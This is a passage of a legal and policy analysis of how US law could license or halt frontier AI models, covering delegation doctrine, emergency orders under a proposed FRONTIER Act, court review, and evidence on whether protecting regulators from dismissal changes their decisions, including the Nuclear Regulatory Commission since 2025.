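Drug law shows how Congress can let a regulator act on new dangers without a standard as broad as "unsafe". In the 1980s chemists could avoid the list of banned drugs by slightly changing a molecule, and the ordinary process for adding a drug was slow. Congress let the Attorney General ban a new substance temporarily when this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety", after considering how people were abusing it and the risk to public health. Daniel and Lyrissa Touby, who had been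 convicted over a drug called Euphoria, argued that Congress had given away its power to define crimes. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Touby v. United States* (1991).

An AI law could use the FRONTIER list and let the Secretary add a new kind of danger for a year, if the Secretary publishes evidence that it could do comparable harm. Congress would then have to decide whether to make the addition permanent. The Secretary could respond to the trading agents within weeks, but could not use the power against a model that merely threatened jobs or embarrassed the President. Congress should also state that the list stays in force if a court strikes down the power to add to it.

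### Licensing under existing law

A President who did not want to wait for Congress to pass a new law would have to rely on an existing statute for the power to require a licence. This would be much riskier, because Congress did not write any of the likely statutes to control the release of AI models.

IEEPA is one candidate, and because it expressly mentions licences, the government would have a better textual argument than it had for tariffs. But the President must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States (Congressional Research Service, 2026). IEEPA might therefore support a licence to provide a model to particular foreign buyers, but it fits poorly when an American company releases a model to American customers. It also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they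 blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A chatbot's developer would surely cite the exemption too.

The export controls that Lutnick used in June are the most practical way to stop a particular model, but they cannot openly require approval for a release to Americans. *Learning Resources* would help a challenger argue that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The government would reply that Congress gave the department much clearer authority over exports than it gave the President over tariffs.

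The FTC might call releasing a dangerous model an unfair practice. It can already sue over a particular product, but a rule requiring every developer to get a licence would greatly extend that power. In 2024 the commission tried to ban nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A Texas judge set the rule aside before it took effect, finding that Congress had not given the FTC the power to make it.

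The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, is even less suited to licensing releases. It mainly helps the government get the goods it needs for national defence, by putting its orders first or allocating scarce supplies. A release licence would do almost the reverse, by keeping a product that is not scarce from the public.

These laws can support orders against some models in some circumstances, but probably not a general requirement to get a licence before release.

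### Rulings that could settle the question

The clearest test would be an appeal by a developer that lost a licence under a broad clause in a new law. The Supreme Court would have to decide whether Congress must give more guidance when the official in charge answers to the President. A challenge to the FCC's power to license broadcasters in the public interest could raise the same issue sooner. If the Court upheld the public-interest standard after *Slaughter*, Congress could use a word like "unsafe" with some confidence, but if the Court struck it down, Congress would need a definition much closer to the one in the FRONTIER Act.

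Thomas and Alito joined Gorsuch's dissent in *Consumers' Research*, so he would need two more votes to adopt a stricter test. Roberts is the most likely to switch because he joined Gorsuch's call for such a test in 2019, but he voted to keep the existing test in 2025, as did Kavanaugh and Barrett. A broad AI clause is therefore more likely than not to survive, especially if Congress states its purpose and gives the Secretary some factors to consider.

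That ruling would still not settle how the major questions doctrine applies to emergencies and national security. Five justices would have to agree on that in a case about a security order, such as another export directive against an AI model. Legion LegalTech's lawsuit might have raised the question, but the Commerce Department lifted the controls within days.

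## How courts would review a licence refusal or shutdown order

A careful definition of danger restrains the Commerce Secretary only if a judge can enforce it in time. People who want the regulator to answer to the President rely on courts to stop a Secretary who halts a model out of spite, while those who want an independent regulator expect a ruling to come after the developer's customers have left. Which side is right depends on when the developer may sue, what the government has to prove, and whether the model stays shut down during the case.

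The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a good test case because it has a detailed emergency procedure. Trahan had not released the text of her revision as of 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the July text is still the one to follow.

### The first 45 days

If officials believed that a developer's newest model was about to help someone attack a power grid, the Secretary could send the developer a provisional order, which would take effect on receipt. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary needs only a "preliminary determination" that the risk is imminent, and can act before anyone has finished a technical assessment. The order may cover the whole model or only certain users and uses. Unless it says otherwise, it also covers modified versions and later models trained largely on the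 model's outputs. A cloud company that knew about the order and kept the servers running would also violate it.

The Secretary must normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent for that, the Secretary may skip the warning but must explain why in writing.

#### Is a hearing afterwards enough?

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law, but due process does not always require a hearing beforehand. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a man argued that the government should have given him a hearing before stopping his disability benefits. The Supreme Court weighed how much he stood to lose, how likely the existing procedure was to produce a mistake, how much a better procedure would reduce that risk, and the burden it would place on the government. The Court decided that a full hearing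 afterwards was enough.

The facts of *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) are closer to an AI emergency. Congress had allowed federal inspectors to shut a strip mine immediately if it endangered the public. The Court upheld this power, noting that a mine operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

The AI developer might wait much longer, because it has 10 days to ask for a hearing and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If the developer asks on the last day, 11 March, it may not get an answer until 10 April. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed up to 90 days for a decision on whether a suspended bank president could return to work. But a grand jury had already looked at the evidence and indicted him, whereas nobody outside the Commerce Department has to look at the evidence for a provisional order. A court would probably accept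 the lack of a hearing before the order but might be less willing to accept a wait of up to 40 days after it.

#### Going to court in March

Under ordinary law, the developer could ask a judge to suspend the order immediately. The judge would ask whether the developer was likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer harm that no later ruling could repair, and whether suspending the order would hurt other people or the public. Lost sales often don't count as irreparable harm because money can make up for them. But a company generally cannot recover that money from the federal government, and some courts treat such losses as irreparable.

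The APA mostly limits such lawsuits to "final" agency action, which usually means that the agency has finished deciding and that its decision has legal consequences. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Environmental Protection Agency had ordered an Idaho couple to restore land where they were about to build a house, and they risked fines for each day they refused. The agency argued that they had to wait until it sued them, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that they could challenge the order in court first.

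The developer's position in March looks much like the Sacketts', but the bill denies the developer the remedy the Sacketts had. It classifies a provisional order as not final and bars every court from suspending one until the Secretary has issued a final order.

The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency section, or the Secretary's structure or authority, violates the Constitution. The developer could therefore argue on 2 March that the 40-day wait denies it due process. But the exception does not clearly cover a claim that the Secretary used a valid law to punish the developer for criticising the President, which is similar to the claim Anthropic won in California.

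A judge might hear that claim anyway. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed an employee after he told the agency he was gay. The Supreme Court would not read a law as barring his constitutional claims from court unless its wording was very clear. Congress could avoid months of argument by adding retaliation to the exception.

A bigger gap is that a court may review a provisional order only as part of a case about a final one. If the Secretary lets the order lapse on 15 April without issuing a final one, the developer can never get an ordinary ruling on the six weeks it lost. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but can issue one against the developer's next model. A Secretary with a grudge could therefore keep each new model off the market for its first 45 days, when much of the publicity and many of the sales come.

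#### Defying the order

The developer could leave the model running and wait for the government to sue. The fine is up to $10 million per violation per day. If the government counted one violation a day, 45 days of defiance would cost up to $450 million. A developer that earned $20 million a day from the model would take in $900 million over the same period, so the fine alone might not deter it.

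The criminal penalty probably would, because anyone who wilfully breaks the order, including an executive, faces up to 10 years in prison. The Attorney General can also ask the Washington district court to make the developer comply. If the government shows a violation, the court must grant the request without the usual proof of irreparable harm. The government can therefore get a court order in March much more easily than the developer can.

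#### The hearing

According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order at the hearing. The bill requires only "adequate evidence", which it does not define. In government contracting, where officials need adequate evidence to suspend a supplier, the phrase means enough evidence to support a reasonable belief. That is a much lower standard than showing that the danger is more likely than not.

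The Secretary may also choose the hearing officer and makes the final decision on the Secretary's own order. This is probably lawful, since the Supreme Court held in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) that the same officials may investigate a case and decide it. Few developers would persuade a Secretary who had already decided, but the hearing is still useful because it lets them put their own test results into the record that a judge will later read.

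Applying early can shorten a provisional order, which ends seven days after the hearing decision if that comes before the 45 days are up. A developer that applied on 1 March would get its answer by 31 March, and the Secretary would then have until 7 April to issue a final order. If the Secretary never decided the application, no final order could follow and the model could return on 15 April, so failing to answer would not prolong the shutdown beyond 45 days.

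### Secret evidence

At the hearing the developer may see "all information on which the Secretary relied". The bill makes no exception for classified material here, although it lets the Secretary remove secrets from a published order and send Congress a classified annex. The developer's lawyers would argue that Congress protected secrets in those provisions and chose not to in this one. The government would reply that the President controls access to secrets, and that Congress can't have meant to let a company see, for example, the name of a spy.

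Even if the government won that argument, it would still owe the developer some due process. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), President Obama had ordered a company with two Chinese owners to sell wind farm sites it had bought in Oregon, near airspace that the Navy used for training. The D.C. Circuit held that due process entitled the company to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, but not to see the classified evidence.

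How much that helps depends on the threat the government alleges. If officials say that a model can break into a certain type of control system, the developer can repeat the test once it knows what the test was. If they say that a foreign intelligence service plans to use the model next week, the unclassified evidence may be only one sentence, and the developer has nothing to test.

A judge can read classified evidence in private, but a judge who hears only from the government will miss mistakes that the developer's engineers would spot. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court relied only on the public record, although the government had also filed classified evidence. Justice Gorsuch approved, because TikTok's lawyers had not seen that evidence. The choice was easy because the government could win without it. If the government needed classified evidence to win, the court could let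 lawyers with security clearances read it on the developer's behalf, as judges did for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. Those lawyers couldn't discuss it with the company's engineers, so the court would also need an independent expert with a clearance.

### The final order in court

By 15 April the Secretary must issue a final order or let the model return. A final order lasts 90 days and needs a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. The longest halt before a renewal is therefore 45 + 90 = 135 days, which would keep the model off until 14 July. The Secretary can renew the order for another 90 days as often as necessary, but must make a fresh finding each time. The developer can challenge each renewal in court.

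The developer can now sue, but only in the federal district court in Washington. That court must set a timetable within 10 days, and both it and the D.C. Circuit must expedite the case. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days over Anthropic's supply chain designation, even after agreeing to an early hearing, so a 90-day order could easily expire before an appeal ended. Courts can still decide a short-lived dispute after it ends if the same company is likely to face it again.

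#### Arbitrary-and-capricious review

The judge may set aside, limit or suspend the order only after determining that it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. This is an unusually strict test for a temporary suspension. A developer normally has to show that it will probably win its case, but here the judge apparently has to decide first that the order is unlawful. A judge with a week to read a thousand pages of test results might refuse a suspension simply because there isn't enough time to decide that.

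The developer also has to overcome the deference that judges show to agencies on uncertain science. In *Baltimore Gas v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak, though it admitted that it could not be sure. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent and wrote that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

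The Court repeated this point in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a basin in Utah. An appeals court wanted a fuller environmental study of the drilling and refining that the line might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed and told judges to defer to an agency's choices about what such a study covers, if those choices fall within a broad range of reasonableness.

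In both cases deference helped someone who wanted to build something. In an AI case it would favour the Secretary's decision, whether that was to halt a model or to license it.

Deference has limits, however. Since *Loper Bright*, the judge decides what words such as "impending" mean. The judge also looks for gaps in the agency's reasoning, which can be easy to see even when the science is complicated. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to suspend a plan to cut smog in 23 states because the agency had probably not explained whether the plan still made sense if some of the states dropped out. A developer could point to a similar gap if the Secretary had taken no action against a rival's model that did worse on the same test, and the written finding did not mention it.

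The July text makes such holes harder to find than it should. If the Secretary has published methods for judging these risks, the department must apply them and include the results in the finding. If not, the department need not prepare a technical assessment. A Secretary who wanted to avoid scrutiny could therefore publish no methods. Congress could set a deadline for publishing methods and forbid final orders without an assessment after that date.

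#### What the developer gets if it wins

The D.C. Circuit sometimes sends a badly explained decision back to the agency but leaves it in force. Under the test from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), a case about licence fees, the court considers how serious the fault is and how much disruption cancelling the decision would cause. A judge who found the Secretary's reasons inadequate but feared for the power grid might well do the same, and the developer would win its case but its model would stay switched off. The judge could instead use the power to "limit" the order, for example by letting verified hospitals and universities use the model while the Secretary wrote a better explanation.

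The developer would not get its lost sales back in any of these cases. The bill provides no compensation for an unlawful order.

#### Orders outside the procedure

The FRONTIER Act would make this procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other order on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could ask the Washington court to block it without waiting 45 days.

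But this protection depends on the government's reason. Trump's order against Anthropic in February came out of a contract dispute, and the Commerce Department cited foreign military intelligence in its June letter. A Secretary who wanted to avoid the hearing could cite it again. The developer would then have to prove that fear of an imminent catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason.

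### Fines and juries

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined a hedge fund manager and his firm $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before one of its own judges. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the manager was entitled to a jury, because the case closely resembled the fraud claims that ordinary courts have heard for centuries.

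Lower courts then had to decide which other fines need a jury. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia let the Federal Aviation Administration fine a paint company $1,900 in-house over a leaking shipment, because the packing rules had no real equivalent in older law. The same court stopped the Labor Department from deciding in-house that a New Jersey farm owed more than $500,000 over its treatment of seasonal workers, because the claim looked much like an ordinary contract dispute. Fining a developer for a late safety report would be more like the paint case, while fining it for misleading customers about a model's safety would be more like *Jarkesy*.

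The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem because the Attorney General has to sue for the fine in a district court, where the developer can have a jury. But the jury would decide only whether the developer broke the order, and under *Tull v. United States* (1987) the judge may set the amount of the fine. The jury could not consider whether the model had been dangerous, because the bill does not let a developer reopen the validity of a final order when the government sues to enforce it.

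The Supreme Court accepted a similar rule in *Yakus v. United States* (1944). A Boston meat dealer prosecuted for selling beef above the wartime price limit could not argue at his trial that the limit was invalid, because he could have challenged it earlier in a special court. A developer that defied a final order would be in much the same position. One that defied a provisional order would have a better defence if the order had lapsed, because Congress had given it no court in which to challenge the order's reasons.

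### Refusing, delaying and revoking a licence

An emergency order takes away something the developer already has. Under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, a developer may not have a licence yet, so court review would help it much less.

If a court suspends a refusal, the developer still has no licence. If the regulator's reasons were bad, the court would normally tell it to decide again. Due process may not help either, because it protects an applicant only if the law entitles the applicant to the licence. A developer whose model passes a published test has a strong due process claim if the regulator must license every model that passes. The developer probably has no such claim if the regulator may refuse whenever it sees a danger, though a court can still review the regulator's reasons under the APA.

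Delay is worse for the developer than a refusal, because the agency has given no reasons for a court to review. A court can order an agency to stop delaying unreasonably, but it generally can't tell the agency what to decide, and it may not act even when the agency has missed a legal deadline. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the Food and Drug Administration was taking far longer than the 180 days Congress allowed for decisions on generic drugs. The D.C. Circuit agreed that the agency was breaking the law but refused to intervene, because an order would only have moved Barr's applications ahead of other companies'.

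An AI developer might do better than Barr because, with only a handful of frontier developers, it would have few other applicants to jump ahead of. A deadline after which it could release the model anyway, as in the American AI Security Act, would help it more than any lawsuit.

Revocation is the easiest of the three decisions for a developer to challenge in court. A developer that already holds a licence normally has a right to due process before losing it, in addition to the notice required by the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). A court order suspending the revocation would also restore the licence while the case is heard.

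| Decision | What a court can usually order | Effect of suspending the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A new decision | The developer still has no licence |
| Delay | A decision by a certain date | There is no decision to suspend |
| Revocation | Return of the licence | The model goes back on sale |
| Final emergency order (July FRONTIER text) | Cancellation or narrowing of the order | The model goes back on sale, at least for some users |

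#### A tougher law for building permits

Congress has just passed much stronger protection for companies that hold construction permits. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which covers projects such as pipelines and power lines, passed the Senate 63 to 32 in November. The House passed it on 1 December and sent it to Trump, who had strongly supported it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026).

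Under the act, an agency that revokes a permit must prove in court that one of six exceptions applies, as National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA* explains. If the agency fails, the company gets back its permit, its reasonable legal fees and some of the costs of the delay. A company that proves bad faith also gets 25% to 50% of what it spent on development and construction. Applicants for certain energy projects can sue over a bad-faith refusal, or a delay of more than 60 days past a deadline, if it is part of a pattern of unequal treatment.

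If Congress copied the bad-faith rule for AI, a developer that had spent $2 billion on a model could win $500 million to $1 billion. The risk of such an award might discourage a vindictive Secretary, although taxpayers would pay it. It might also discourage an honest Secretary who had good but incomplete evidence of danger, since the government would pay nothing for failing to act.

One exception lets an agency revoke a permit to prevent urgent and specific harm, but only based on new information it did not consider when it granted the permit. An AI regulator could use that exception if a licensed model turned out to have an unexpected hacking ability, but not if officials knew about the ability when they granted the licence and misjudged it. A much broader exception covers action under "any applicable law or regulation", and if courts read it literally, little of the protection will remain.

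The same act makes it harder for other people to stop a project by putting a 150-day limit on some legal challenges and restricting who may sue and what a court may order. *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a letter to senators from scholars of environmental and energy law, criticizes the act's "forever permits" and lists "no remedy for a proven violation" among its twelve worst features. The scholars mainly fear that a project will do irreversible damage, such as destroying a wetland, before anyone can stop it. A similar law for AI would carry the same risk, because no court can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them.

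### When the White House directed the result

If a White House aide had phoned the Secretary the night before the developer's model was shut down in March, the call's value to the developer in court would depend on what the aide said and whether anyone could prove it.

If the aide said that the President wanted stricter safety tests for every company, the developer probably has no case. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold the Federal Communications Commission's decision to stop excusing isolated swear words on television. The Court held that an agency must admit that it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old. Elections are supposed to change policy, and supporters of presidential control want them to.

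The aide might instead have said that the developer's chief executive had insulted the President and needed to learn a lesson. The developer would then rely on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In that case, an earlier Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, had added a citizenship question to the census, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Documents showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to ask for it. The Court found that he could lawfully have added the question on the evidence before him, but it still sent the decision back, by five votes to four, because the reason he gave seemed "contrived".

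That ruling is the best evidence that courts won't accept every technical-sounding excuse from a Secretary. But the Court added that a decision isn't unlawful just because politics or the President's priorities influenced it. The challengers also needed emails and testimony from inside the government, which courts normally allow only after a strong showing of bad faith. The ruling came 15 months after Ross's decision, but the delay did little harm because the census was still ahead. A developer whose model stayed off for 15 months might go out of business, and even if it survived, the model would be badly out of date.

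The government could also claim that conversations with the White House are privileged, and it could cite *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018). In that case the Court voted five to four to uphold a ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, despite Trump's earlier calls to keep Muslims out. The majority accepted the order's national security reasons because they were plausible on their own. The case was about foreigners entering the country, so it does not fit an American developer well, but a cautious judge could use it to avoid examining the President's real motives.

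The developer would find it hardest to win if the aide was angry and the model was also dangerous. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a school board had declined to rehire a teacher partly because he had told a radio station about its dress code. The Court held that the board could still win if it would have made the same decision anyway. A Secretary with bad test results on file could likewise argue that those results would have led to the same decision.

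The D.C. Circuit faced a similar problem in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), when environmentalists complained that President Carter and his staff had discussed a pollution rule for coal power stations with the agency writing it. The judges upheld the rule because the evidence supported it. They admitted that a President's private pressure might sometimes change an agency's decision without leaving any sign in the record, but thought courts had to accept this. That leaves judges much less able to restrain an AI regulator the President controls, because a Secretary will be able to find some evidence against most frontier models.

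Congress can make the pressure easier to detect by requiring that the Under Secretary for AI Security advise the Secretary in writing and that the court receive the advice. The FRONTIER Act already requires the Secretary to consult the Under Secretary before making a finding, though not to follow the advice. A written record would let a judge see whether the department's own expert had advised against the halt. That record would be weaker evidence than it sounds, since the Secretary can probably dismiss an Under Secretary whose advice is unwelcome.

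### The cost of each kind of mistake

A judge can err by keeping a harmless model off the market or by allowing a dangerous one back on, and the costs of these errors can be very different. Suppose a 90-day halt costs a developer and its customers $30 million a day, or $2.7 billion in total. If the model could otherwise cause a $100 billion disaster in that time, the halt is worth it when the chance of disaster is above 2.7%. For a $5 billion disaster, the chance would have to be above 54%.

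The time period matters as much as the size of the disaster. Keeping the model off for another 10 days while the judge reads the evidence costs $300 million, which is worth it if the chance of the $100 billion disaster in those 10 days is above 0.3%. Nobody can measure such chances accurately, and this calculation leaves out a good deal, including what people would pay to avoid being killed. Still, it shows why a judge might sensibly leave a weakly supported order in place for another week but not for several months.

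The government should therefore have to prove more the longer a halt lasts. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, because a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and a final one needs a written finding. But the court's test gets no stricter with time, even at the third or fourth renewal, and almost no court review is available for the first 45 days. That 45-day period adds more to the risk of wrongly halting a model than anything else in the bill. If a judge could suspend a provisional order after 10 days, on the ordinary test of who will probably win and who would suffer more, the Secretary would still have enough time to deal with a real emergency.

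The ban on repeating a provisional order without new facts increases the opposite risk, that of wrongly letting a model run. Suppose the department suspects a model in March, can't prove anything by 15 April and lets the order lapse. If it works out in May what the March evidence meant, it may have no new "facts and circumstances" to justify a second order. Congress could count a new test result as a new fact, even if the model hadn't changed.

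Some mistakes are also easier to undo than others. If a court wrongly lets a company run a model on its own computers, the company can switch it off again, so the court can risk allowing it under close monitoring. The court should be much slower to let a developer publish the weights, because they can't be recalled. Google could survive a mistaken 135-day halt of one model, but a start-up with a single product might run out of money in June. A milder order, such as one blocking a single use, does less harm if it is mistaken, so a judge could reasonably accept weaker evidence for it.

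Courts would be much less likely to intervene if the Secretary left a friend's dangerous model alone. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs that states used for lethal injections, and it declined. The Supreme Court held that judges normally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Even when they can, the person suing has to show a personal injury. In 2024 the Court unanimously held that doctors who did not prescribe an abortion pill could not sue over looser rules for it. Someone who fears that an AI model will cause a disaster would probably fail for the same reason, unless Congress gave a state or an auditor a clear right to sue.

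## Whether protection from dismissal changes what regulators do

Supporters of an independent regulator assume that an official whom the President cannot freely dismiss will make different decisions. Researchers have tested versions of that assumption for more than 30 years, though mostly by studying central banks and telephone regulators rather than agencies that license dangerous technology.

### Central banks and inflation

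In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers scored the central banks of 16 rich countries for independence and compared the scores with inflation from 1955 to 1988. Prices rose by about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and by about 8% in New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent. Countries with independent banks did not have slower growth or higher unemployment.

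Germany might have had low inflation even without an independent central bank. Hyperinflation destroyed Germans' savings in 1923, and for decades afterwards voters would probably have punished any government that let prices rise. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that banks and other lenders, who lose money when prices rise, lobby both for low inflation and for an independent central bank. A country where they are powerful could then have both without one causing the other. In *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?* (1997), Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron compared about 60 countries and found that central bank independence explained little of the difference in inflation after allowing for factors such as openness to trade and past inflation.

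Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled 59 studies in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (2010). They found that published results exaggerated the benefits of independence, but some effect remained after they corrected for this. In a separate paper that year, covering more than 100 countries, they found no general relationship between independence and inflation.

Britain offers a cleaner test because the change there was sudden. On 6 May 1997, five days after an election, the new government announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. Investors' expectations of inflation, estimated from bond prices, soon fell by roughly half a percentage point. National history cannot explain such a quick fall. But the government had given the Bank a new power without making its governor harder to dismiss.

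Most of this research relies on measures of independence that give little weight to protection from dismissal. In the best-known index of legal independence, from Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti's *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), limits on lending to the government make up half the score and the rules on dismissing the governor only about 5%. A central bank could therefore score highly even if the government could dismiss its governor at will.

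Cukierman and colleagues also counted how often central bank governors left office in practice. Argentina's governors had four-year terms, but by custom they offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average. In poorer countries, inflation was higher where governors changed often, whatever legal protection they had. High inflation may cause the turnover, though. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and de Haan later found, in data from 137 countries, that it makes a governor more likely to lose the job.

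Legal protection also did not stop President Nixon from pressing Arthur Burns, chair of the Federal Reserve, for lower interest rates before the 1972 election. In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel used records of contacts between Presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. He estimated that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's raises prices by about 7% over the next decade without helping the economy grow. The estimate depends heavily on his reading of the Nixon years. If it is right, a President can do a lot of harm without the power to dismiss officials freely, and might do more with it.

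### Telephone companies and other regulated firms

An AI licensing agency would be more like a telephone regulator than a central bank, because AI licensing and telephone regulation both involve decisions that help or hurt particular companies. When European countries opened their telephone markets to competition, new companies had to pay the existing national company to connect their customers' calls, and a regulator controlled the price. Many governments still owned part of the national company, so they gained from a high price.

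In *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (2006), Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman studied the prices new telephone companies paid to connect to the established company's network in 15 EU countries from 1997 to 2003. New companies paid more where the government owned a larger share of the established company. This effect was weaker where the regulator had more legal safeguards for its independence.

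This is probably the most relevant result for AI, since the American government now owns part of Intel and could one day own part of a frontier developer. But 15 countries is a small sample, and governments that strengthened their regulators were often also selling their shares and encouraging competition. The measure of independence combined several safeguards, so it does not isolate protection from dismissal. A price per minute is also much easier to compare between countries than a judgment that a model is safe enough to release.

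Research on publicly traded utilities in the EU from 1994 to 2004 found that they invested more once their country had an independent regulator. Investors may have trusted such a regulator not to cut prices after they had paid for the pipes and cables. This fits Mukunda's argument that companies can plan around stable rules, but more investment does not mean customers were better protected.

#### Independence on paper and in practice

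Researchers disagree about how much the law affects a regulator's independence in practice. Martino Maggetti compared West European regulators in *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007) and found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. In *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop found that legal safeguards did increase independence, which they measured by how often agency heads left, especially after a change of government. This measure is imperfect because an official who always obeys the government may also keep the job for years.

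Protection can also lead politicians to choose regulators more carefully, because a government that cannot dismiss a regulator has more reason to appoint a loyal one. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik's *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2016) examined more than 700 senior appointments at regulators in 16 West European countries. The more legal independence an agency had, the more likely its new leaders were to have ties to a governing party.

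In *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991), Dan Wood and Richard Waterman tracked the output of seven federal agencies, including the FTC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), under Presidents Carter and Reagan. All seven responded to political pressure, and new appointees had more effect than budgets or legislation. For-cause protection therefore did not keep politics out of the FTC and the NRC, although it might have slowed the changes or prevented worse interference in individual cases.

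### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

The NRC is the closest American model for an AI licensing agency, and its members lost their job security in practice a year before *Slaughter*. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat, although the law gave commissioners for-cause protection. Republicans said Hanson had slowed reactor approvals, while Democrats called the dismissal illegal, according to E&E News' *NRC nominee vows to promote safety, independence*. Annie Caputo, a Republican, left in July for family reasons, leaving the commission with three of its usual five members, as Timothy Gardner reported for Reuters.

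Three weeks before dismissing Hanson, Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to rewrite its regulations. The order also limits the agency to 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for licence renewals. If the agency misses a deadline, the order restricts the fees it can collect, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026).

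At a Senate hearing that September, Adam Schiff, who later wrote the MONITOR Act, asked the two remaining Democrats about the risk of dismissal. Matthew Marzano called dismissal a "possibility" if he refused a reactor design the administration favoured, but said he would still refuse an unsafe one. Bradley Crowell said he could be fired "on any given day", according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators fear dismissal if they slow Trump nuclear power plans*. David Wright, then the chair, confirmed that an administration official had told the agency it would be expected to "rubber-stamp" reactors approved by the Energy or Defense departments, according to E&E News' *Dem NRC members warn they could be fired over safety decisions*.

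#### Faster licences

The agency did speed up. In 2026 it issued TerraPower its first construction permit for a commercial reactor in nearly a decade, nine months ahead of schedule. It also renewed a South Carolina plant's licence in under 12 months, the agency's fastest renewal ever. These figures come from the May transcript of the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Proposed Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

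Fear of dismissal is only one possible explanation for faster licensing at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act to speed up the agency in July 2024, before Trump returned to office. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who criticised Hanson's dismissal, credited the act, well-prepared applicants and the commission's staff. TerraPower's chief executive said the commission had begun improving four or five years earlier. The new chair, Ho Nieh, told senators that reviewers used to spend time on details that did not affect safety, such as a ventilation system near a reactor.

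If Nieh is right, the agency sped up permits by dropping work that protected nobody, so its reviews may be no less careful. But Crowell warned that the agency had met its new deadlines while reviewing applications roughly one at a time, and might struggle when several arrived together.

#### Inspections and staff

The NRC also planned to inspect existing plants less. In March, Nilsen (2026) described an internal proposal to cut inspection hours by 40% overall and by 56% for emergency preparedness in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*. The agency defended the plan by pointing to years of improving safety at the plants. One NRC employee worried about missed problems but did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident.

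By May the commission had approved changes to the inspection programme. One would, by the end of 2027, let plant operators run the mock attacks that test their own security. Marzano objected when he voted, because a 2005 law requires these exercises to be free of conflicts of interest. He put his objection in writing although he knew the President might dismiss him.

Crowell gave the most direct evidence that the threat of dismissal affects behaviour. He told the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that commissioners now had to "think a little bit twice" before speaking, and that their fear of being fired spread to the staff. He named no decision that this fear had changed. He is a Democrat who once worked for Whitehouse, so he had some reason to criticise the administration, but he also risked his job by doing so.

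Crowell said that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired only 59. *Nuclear Power*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, put the net loss at about 500 between July 2024 and June 2026 and found that most of those who left had retired voluntarily. The nuclear industry was hiring again and could pay more. Nieh said that some staff had left because of long commutes or to find jobs they could do from home. In two years, the agency had also used the ADVANCE Act to give performance bonuses to only 18 people, and it had not used its new powers under the Act to hire directly or set more competitive pay.

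#### New rules

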